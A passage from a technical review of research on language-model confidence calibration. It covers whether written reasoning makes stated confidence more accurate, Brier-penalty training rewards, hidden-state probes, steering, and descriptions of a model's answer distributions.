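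This is strong evidence of overconfidence in this setup, but the size of the gap depends on the dropout rate, because more dropout would spread the votes more widely. GPT-2 is also a very small model by current standards, and there are no matching vote counts for a version that reasons in text.

The variation may still give some information about the model's uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20% noise into the continuous steps, the most common of five answers changed on about 24% of problems, but the average number of right answers fell only from 1.55 to 1.50. Most of the changes were therefore probably from one wrong answer to another, so an unstable answer would be a sign that the model may be wrong. But dropout may have caused some of the changes, since it can change the most common of five answers even without added noise.

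You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, tested both dropout and Gaussian noise. They describe the variation from dropout as epistemic uncertainty. Each pattern of disabled units acts like a slightly different version of the model, so dropout approximates the disagreement between versions that a single deployed model lacks. They describe the variation from Gaussian noise as aleatoric. This label is harder to defend, because noise in a model's vectors doesn't make a clear question ambiguous. To a first approximation, the variance of the output is

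σ² J Jᵀ

where J describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the continuous state. This measures sensitivity to a disturbance whose size the researchers choose. They tuned both the noise and the dropout rate to maximize how often at least one of 64 runs was right, so nothing ties the resulting spread to the model's actual doubt.

Their results resemble those of Wang and colleagues. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, a single deterministic Coconut run answered 34.0% of problems correctly, and at least one of four dropout runs was correct on 46.7%. For written reasoning with the same base model, the figures were 42.9% and 50.7%. Sampling added more correct answers in continuous reasoning, but a majority vote over the continuous runs scored 33.6%, no better than the single deterministic run.

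Dropout did much less for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned its continuous steps from images of written reasoning. One run was right on 37.5% of GSM8K problems, and at least one of 16 runs was right on 39.7%, so all 16 were wrong on about 60%. Agreement among runs would be falsely reassuring if the wrong runs mostly gave the same answer, whereas scattered answers would be a useful warning. You et al. report how often the runs included a right answer, which doesn't show how much the wrong answers agreed.

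Scorers trained to read the continuous steps chose answers slightly more accurately than a vote did. Their highest accuracy on GSM8K was 33.4% for Wang and colleagues and 35.4% for You and colleagues. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports a more promising result, that a classifier could readily tell right from wrong reasoning in the continuous states of the model examined.

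## Does written reasoning make stated confidence more accurate?

When a model states its confidence after reasoning in writing, its input includes all of that reasoning. This should make the stated confidence more accurate if the reasoning includes failed attempts and open doubts, but reasoning that supports only one answer could make the stated confidence too high.

The best evidence shows that written reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, mostly in models that consider several answers before choosing one. Training that rewards honest confidence has a larger effect than asking a model to write about its doubts.

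### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions. The other four are the maths and non-maths parts of two difficult multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

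The study prompted every model to work through the question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Because this led the ordinary models to write some reasoning too, the study compares short reasoning with long.

The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but the full results contain a fourth exception. The main tables also give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which suggests a copying error. The table below shows two other pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, with the ordinary model's figure first.

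| Models | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8 / 72.7 | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7 / 49.1 | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4 / 82.4 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.675 / 0.777 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0 / 57.0 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.643 / 0.721 |

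Factual questions make a good test because long reasoning doesn't raise accuracy much on them, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration. On TriviaQA, ordinary Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely stated confidence below 50%.

The gains in discrimination were less consistent on the exams. On the non-maths part of SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error was 0.245, compared with 0.431 for Qwen2.5, but its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. On the maths part, GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than GLM-4 (0.633 against 0.681). According to Yoon and colleagues, ordinary models tend to state 95% confidence when their result appears among the options and 85% when they have to choose the nearest one. The researchers call this advantage unearned, but an overseer looking for errors could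 still use it.

### Which parts of the trace help?

Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on, but the ordinary models' confidence did not consistently improve. In tests by Welch and colleagues, however, answer-token probability rose even when the answer was wrong.

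To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, using GPT-4.1 to rewrite them where necessary. R1-Distill-Qwen then answered from the edited traces.

| Trace | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
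| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

When the reasoning trace lacked alternatives and backtracking, calibration was about as poor as with no trace. Discrimination declined less, keeping about half of its gain on TriviaQA and more than four fifths on NonambigQA. The alternatives therefore seem to mainly affect how high the confidence is, while even a one-sided trace helps the model rank its answers.

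However, the edit removes hedges as well as backtracking. In one published example, the original trace expresses doubt several times about whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish, while the straightened version states it as fact. Removing only the hedges harmed calibration less than the full edit, so the alternatives probably affect calibration too.

Ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their traces didn't reliably improve calibration, so extra length alone isn't enough.

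Reasoning models' calibration advantage also depends on how they are asked to state their confidence. When the researchers asked for a bare number instead of one of ten levels, the reasoning models lost this advantage on NonambigQA in three of four pairs. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better in all four, so their advantage in discrimination depends less on the wording of the request.

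### Does longer reasoning make a model overconfident?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning past a certain point makes models overconfident. They gave 47 questions with tempting wrong answers to Llama-3.1-8B, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. They tested four instructions: answer directly, reason for two or three sentences, work step by step, or try several approaches and check the work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

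The table shows their results. They report accuracy and the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and adding the two gives the average confidence.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Brief | 73% | 98% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Extended | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

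The last column can't be right. Expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so a gap of 49 points rules out an error of 0.044. The gaps show that the model was most overconfident with no reasoning, and that extended reasoning halved its overconfidence. The researchers instead conclude from the last column that calibration was worst after brief reasoning.

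The gap was larger with step-by-step reasoning than with brief reasoning, mostly because accuracy was lower, but with so few questions this could be chance. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and the researchers warn that a model may be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning.

In theory, stated confidence can rise with the length of the reasoning while accuracy stays the same. In one model of reasoning, the language model first draws a hypothesis h₀, and every later token depends on it. As the reasoning gets longer, a larger share of its tokens supports h₀. If stated confidence increases with this share, it also increases with length. Accuracy doesn't change, because the answer is right only if h₀ was right.

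The proof holds accuracy constant only by assuming that the model never revises its first hypothesis, h₀. If half of the first hypotheses are right, and reasoning corrects 40% of the wrong ones but replaces 5% of the right ones with wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%. Overconfidence then grows only if average confidence rises by more than 17.5 points. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their hypotheses, and in their experiment accuracy rose by 28 points.

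The argument is more plausible for traces that never question the first answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible first answer unless it received advice. The straightened traces in the study by Yoon and colleagues support only one answer, and they led to poor calibration.

### Problems with several valid solutions

A model can also be overconfident that it has found every solution to a problem. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for all the solutions and compared their confidence with the share they found. One problem gives ten numbers and asks for all subsets that add up to 62. Five subsets do, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. A model that lists only these two with 95% confidence has found 40% of the solutions, so it counts as overconfident by 55 percentage points.

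The study compares short and long reasoning in three pairs: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. On problems that require finding every possible class timetable, all three short-reasoning models had a calibration error above 0.78. With long reasoning, the error was below 0.10 for o4-mini but still above 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. Longer reasoning traces were associated with lower confidence, and extra rounds of reflection helped a model find more solutions while lowering its confidence.

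Despite the title, these results largely agree with those of Yoon and colleagues, because the overconfidence was worst with short reasoning. The study includes no condition without reasoning, and only the Qwen pair uses the same model on both sides of the comparison.

The wording of the request may explain part of the overconfidence. Guan and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in the "proposed answer", which could mean confidence that the list is complete or that its items are correct. On the subset problems, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning found only 21% of the solutions, but 86% of the subsets it listed were right. Its calibration error of 0.68 implies an average confidence of about 90% if it was overconfident throughout. That is far too high if it was rating the list's completeness, but about right if it was rating the listed items. On timetables, its confidence was similar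 but only 55% of its listed solutions were right, so it was overconfident on either reading.

### Why the results differ

Overconfidence can shrink because accuracy rises or because confidence falls. On the trap questions, accuracy rose while confidence stayed above 95%, so the model solved more problems without becoming noticeably better at judging its answers. On the factual questions, confidence moved closer to accuracy, which hardly changed. This is better evidence of improved judgement.

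How much a model revises as it reasons also depends on the task. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen considered Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles, and its confidence rose and fell as it compared them. A trap question has one tempting wrong answer, and a model that reasons for only two or three sentences may never consider another. When the answer is a list, a model can check every item it has found without searching for the ones it has missed.

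Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. Without hedges, R1-Distill-Qwen became more overconfident on TriviaQA, stating 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. But its answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% usually wrong, so its AUROC improved.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mei and colleagues, who found that deeper reasoning can make reasoning models even more overconfident, but that having them examine their own reasoning can improve calibration.

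### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

A scoring rule such as the Brier score can make honest confidence pay. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected Brier penalty is

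p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is smallest when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%. Without squaring, the penalty would be the plain gap between confidence and outcome, and its average would be 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model could lower its penalty by exaggerating.

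Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence gets no penalty. The logarithmic score, another common rule, has the same problem even when the reward for correctness is added. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0%.

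The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
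|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model's HotpotQA figures are what it would get by always stating 100% confidence. Comparing it with the model trained with the Brier penalty is somewhat unfair, because it had no practice in stating confidence, so the researchers trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA but only to 0.24 on the other tasks. The Brier penalty still did better on both.

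The model trained with the penalty also writes an analysis of its doubts before it states its confidence. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The model trained with it was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, and sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

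### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons, its confidence can only reflect how likely it is to solve the question. Afterwards, its confidence can reflect the particular answer it reached. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence at both points and train each towards its own target, using the Brier penalty. If a model solves a question in 8 of 32 attempts, the target before reasoning is 25% in every attempt. The target after reasoning is 100% in the 8 successful attempts and 0% in the other 24.

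The next table shows results on mathematics problems for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a model states its confidence twice, the figures are for the statement it makes after reasoning.

| Confidence training | 7B calibration error | 7B AUROC | 30B calibration error | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
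| After reasoning only | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The larger model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning was well calibrated, but its stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only about as well as chance. It apparently stated a confidence close to its average accuracy every time.

With CALIBER, reasoning clearly improved how well the larger model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence fell from 94% to 87% for right answers and from 91% to 65% for wrong ones, so the gap grew from about 2 to 22 percentage points. Some of this improvement may come from the different training targets, since only the second target depends on whether the given answer is right.

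Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether they matter. On the mathematics problems, the swap raised the larger model's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered the smaller model's, from 0.028 to 0.024. It made calibration worse for both models on three other sets of questions. The results on those sets are more trustworthy because the researchers selected each model's best checkpoint using the same mathematics problems on which they report results.

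Those other sets also show the method's limits. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model was right only 5% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 88% before reasoning and still about 45% afterwards.

### Training on confidence labels alone

Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics problems and used the share of right answers as a confidence label. They then fine-tuned two small models to predict this label after answering. They computed the training loss only on the confidence tokens and gave the models no examples of how to check their work.

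Llama-3.2-3B nevertheless began to check its answers, with phrases such as "let me double-check". GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found such checks in 20% of Llama's answers, up from less than 1.5%. The checks and the longest answers came mostly when the model's confidence was low. On the GSM8K test problems, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.207 to 0.057, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved less, and its AUROC hardly changed on harder mathematics problems.

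Llama's answers were 49 tokens shorter with random labels than with correct ones, which removed most of the extra length. So the extra length depends on whether the labels match the questions. But random labels still reduced the calibration error to about 0.11, so much of the calibration gain may come simply from stating high confidence less often.

Jang and colleagues also asked Llama to try another approach when its stated confidence was 0 or 10%, and its accuracy on those questions rose by about 55 percentage points. Some of this gain would probably come from any second attempt, since most of the first answers were wrong.

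The model's confidence was about equally well calibrated before and after it reasoned. The researchers take this as evidence that its confidence reflects internal uncertainty and depends little on the written reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the training labels were the same for right and wrong attempts at a question, so the model was not trained to lower its confidence when its reasoning went wrong on a particular attempt.

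## Does stated confidence match what the model's internal states show?

When a model's stated confidence is inaccurate, the model may lack the information to do better, or its hidden states may contain information that is missing from the text. Researchers investigate this with probes, small classifiers that predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right. Probes usually predict this better than the model's stated confidence does, so the text leaves out some information about correctness. But much of what probes detect is whether the model knows the topic, not whether a particular answer is right.

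### How a probe for correctness works

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, and another model graded the answers. The researchers recorded the hidden state h at the last token before each answer, when the reasoning trace was complete. They then fitted a set of weights w and a constant b so that the following formula gives high values for right answers and low values for wrong ones:

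p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a hidden state contained only the numbers 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and b = −0.1, the sum would be 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the probe would estimate a 65% chance that the answer is right.

The researchers tested the probe on new TriviaQA questions and on three question sets that weren't used to train it. The table shows calibration error for Qwen3-14B.

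| Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did, on every set and for both models.

Part of this advantage comes from the probe's training on graded answers. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA to rescale Qwen's stated confidence, its calibration error on that dataset fell to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. On the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average error of 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. An overseer can therefore correct stated confidence on familiar kinds of question, but the correction may fail on new ones.

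A probe can score well just by separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. The Qwen probe's AUROC was only 0.65 among different answers to the same question, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Probes also miss consistent mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that answer a 67% chance of being right. The probe's ranking carried over from TriviaQA to mathematics problems, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy.

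A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the hidden state records that a question is about a small village, and the model usually gets such questions wrong. The probe will learn to give these answers low scores, even if nothing in the model connects small villages with doubt. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change it in the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

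### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models are overconfident because their stated confidence doesn't reflect information they already contain. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt they asked the model only to solve a problem, and in another they asked it only to rate its confidence that it could.

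The researchers trained one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In the Qwen base model, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on unseen questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

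This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give matching readings. If one probe uses only the first number in the hidden state and the other uses only the second, their cosine is 0, but their readings agree whenever the two numbers rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing groups of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random groups. But when they compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence states with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy states, the cosine reached 0.26, so the two signals partly overlap.

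When a single prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence rating, this cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore can't be an effect of written reasoning, though it may be a response to being asked for both at once.

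They then changed the model's stated confidence by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. To find the direction, they compared prompts that led the model to state more than 75% confidence with prompts that led it to state less than 25% on the same question. On mathematics problems, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. This shows that the steering direction affects stated confidence, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the accuracy direction.

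To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar set the steering strength separately for each question. If the probe estimates that Llama has a 29% chance of success, for example, they use a strength of about −0.5, at which Llama's stated confidence averages 29%. The table shows calibration error on mathematics problems.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0-fold |
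| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4-fold |

The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but its figures give a wider range. The results show that a stated number can convey the probe's estimate, but not that the model can find this estimate itself, since the probe supplies it. The system could print the probe's number directly instead.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

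Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests whether a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. In the first phase, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates how likely its answer is to be right. In the second phase, it sees its answer again and chooses between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The first phase doesn't mention this choice.

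The study covers eight model setups, four with reasoning and four without. The four without were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B with thinking turned off. They answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, one factual and one scientific. Kumaran compared their stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option, after calibrating that probability on other questions. The table shows the AUROC for correctness and how much better each signal predicted the later decision.

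| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median extra AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, ten levels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

Token probability predicted correctness and the later decision about equally well, while stated confidence predicted the decision clearly better than it predicted correctness. The pattern also held when Kumaran removed the second prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option.

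The difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures readiness to commit. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For example, if the model usually states 80% confidence for answers with a certain token probability but states 90% for one of them, the remainder is 10 points. For the ten-level ratings, this remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't predict still had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness.

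Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reports readiness to commit to an answer. But a model that misjudges its own knowledge could produce the same pattern. If it overestimates its knowledge of geography, it will state high confidence in its geography answers and stick with them, whether or not they are right. Under either explanation, stated confidence predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

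The hidden states of Gemma 4 show a similar split. Kumaran trained linear probes on the state just after the answer, before the second prompt. The probes predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two probe directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). The correctness probe did no better than the two confidence ratings and token probability combined. This is evidence against the hidden states containing much more information about the model's errors than its outputs do, at least information that a linear probe can detect.

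Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the stated-confidence direction, after removing the part it shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. The direction therefore affects the model's decisions, in addition to being detectable with a probe.

### The result for reasoning models

The four reasoning setups were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with thinking turned on. Kumaran tested them on four question sets and included the reasoning trace when asking for both the confidence rating and the later decision. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16. Because both prompts contained the same trace, its wording may have influenced both responses.

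Token probabilities were available for seven combinations, and in four of them stated confidence was better than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Token probability is a weaker baseline in reasoning models, because after a long trace it mostly measures whether the answer fits the trace. The result therefore doesn't mean that stated confidence is unusually accurate in these models.

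To reduce this problem on two of the question sets, Kumaran cut each trace off at 95% of its length and asked for an answer there. On a harder set, SuperGPQA, the models often hadn't settled on an answer by that point, and Gemini's token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.52. The AUROC was still only 0.58 after the complete trace. A single measurement can be taken too early or too late, and it reflects only one trace.

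### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

Most users have no access to hidden states, so Xi and colleagues used the probe to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. They sampled 20 reasoning traces for each training question, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence number in each trace with the probe's score. Another model rejected traces whose wording didn't fit the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

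In one example, Qwen is asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture and wrongly answers York with 85% confidence. The probe gives the answer a score of 0.665, so the training trace keeps York but changes both mentions of 85% to 66%. The model therefore learns to report the probe's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

The next table shows Qwen3-14B's average results on the three datasets other than TriviaQA. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly with a Brier penalty.

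| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on the model's accuracy per question | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on agreement across samples | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score per trace | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average score per question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

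Nearly all the improvement comes from the new labels, since fine-tuning with the original numbers left the calibration error at 0.522. ConfTuner had the best AUROC, but it trains only the final confidence number. When its responses also stated a confidence in the trace, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's score for each trace.

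The probe's labels worked better than the accuracy labels, even though they were less accurate estimates of how often the model answered each training question correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model learns labels more easily when they reflect its own hidden states. In one test, they combined the probe's ranking of the traces with the values of the accuracy labels, and the calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.145. But the trained model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, rather than using the same internal signal as the probe. The success of the question averages fits this explanation.

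*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how such training can fail. Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence in almost 98% of its answers. Probes on the model's hidden states had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, compared with 0.554 for its stated confidence.

The training labels were based on how many of ten attempts were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it differs from agreement across samples, because ten identical wrong answers would agree fully and still get a label of 5%. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers, but this also removed nearly all the low-confidence labels. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.509, and the registered rules required the experiment to stop.

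Cacioli then kept all 2,000 questions and trained the model again, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. Shuffling the labels between questions gave 0.501, so the gain depended on correct labels. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and on 77% of those it rated at 95%, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli decided to keep all the questions after seeing the first result, so this result needs a new test.

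### Can a model describe its whole answer distribution?

A confidence number applies to one answer and leaves out the other answers the model might have given. A fuller statement would be "I'm 60% sure it's Canberra, but it could also be Sydney". *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure how well such a statement matches the answers a model gives when sampled repeatedly.

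To score a model's summary of its possible answers to a question, researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then take one more and hide a word in it, as in "The capital of Australia is ___". A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading the summary. If the sampled answers are divided between Canberra and Sydney but the summary mentions only Canberra, the judge's predictions will differ. The score is the average distance between the two sets of predictions, so lower is better.

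The researchers tested 20 models on factual questions. The table gives results for five of them, in thousandths.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 103 | 104 | 89 |

Models usually scored worse when asked to reason about the possible answers and then summarize them than when they just stated their most likely answer. Only a few small models improved, by at most 2 points. The most likely answer is a strong baseline because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time for about half the questions. Summaries improved in nearly every case when the model first saw a set of its own sampled answers. With these samples, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88 on one set of questions, while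 summaries that people wrote from samples scored 90.

Reasoning often made the models list alternatives that they would rarely or never give as answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summary mentioned several answers in two thirds of cases where its samples all agreed, and in 85% of cases where they differed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the real spread of the model's answers, though these figures show a modest relationship. The extra alternatives were of some use, since summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer 74% of the time, while the single most likely answer was correct 71% of the time.

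Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. A version of Qwen3 8B trained on 10,000 good summaries improved only on the questions it had seen in training.

Later work has mostly compared written distributions with something other than the model's own answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for behavioural science, tests how well models predict a human population's responses to a question. It found that most general-purpose models gave a more accurate distribution when they described it in words than when they answered repeatedly as individual people. Text can therefore convey a distribution well, but this result doesn't show that a model can describe the distribution of its own answers.

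Other methods score the written distribution against the correct answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts the model for fewer than five candidate answers plus "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty.

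On medical cases, the trained model's lists of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate runs of a model trained to give a single answer. The lists also used fewer tokens, 510 compared with 1,378. However, the first diagnosis was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. In one published example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves no chance for any other disease.

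### How much of the gap comes from words?

The limits of language explain little of the gap when a model states its confidence as a single number. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence p after reasoning, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same combination of correctness reward and Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

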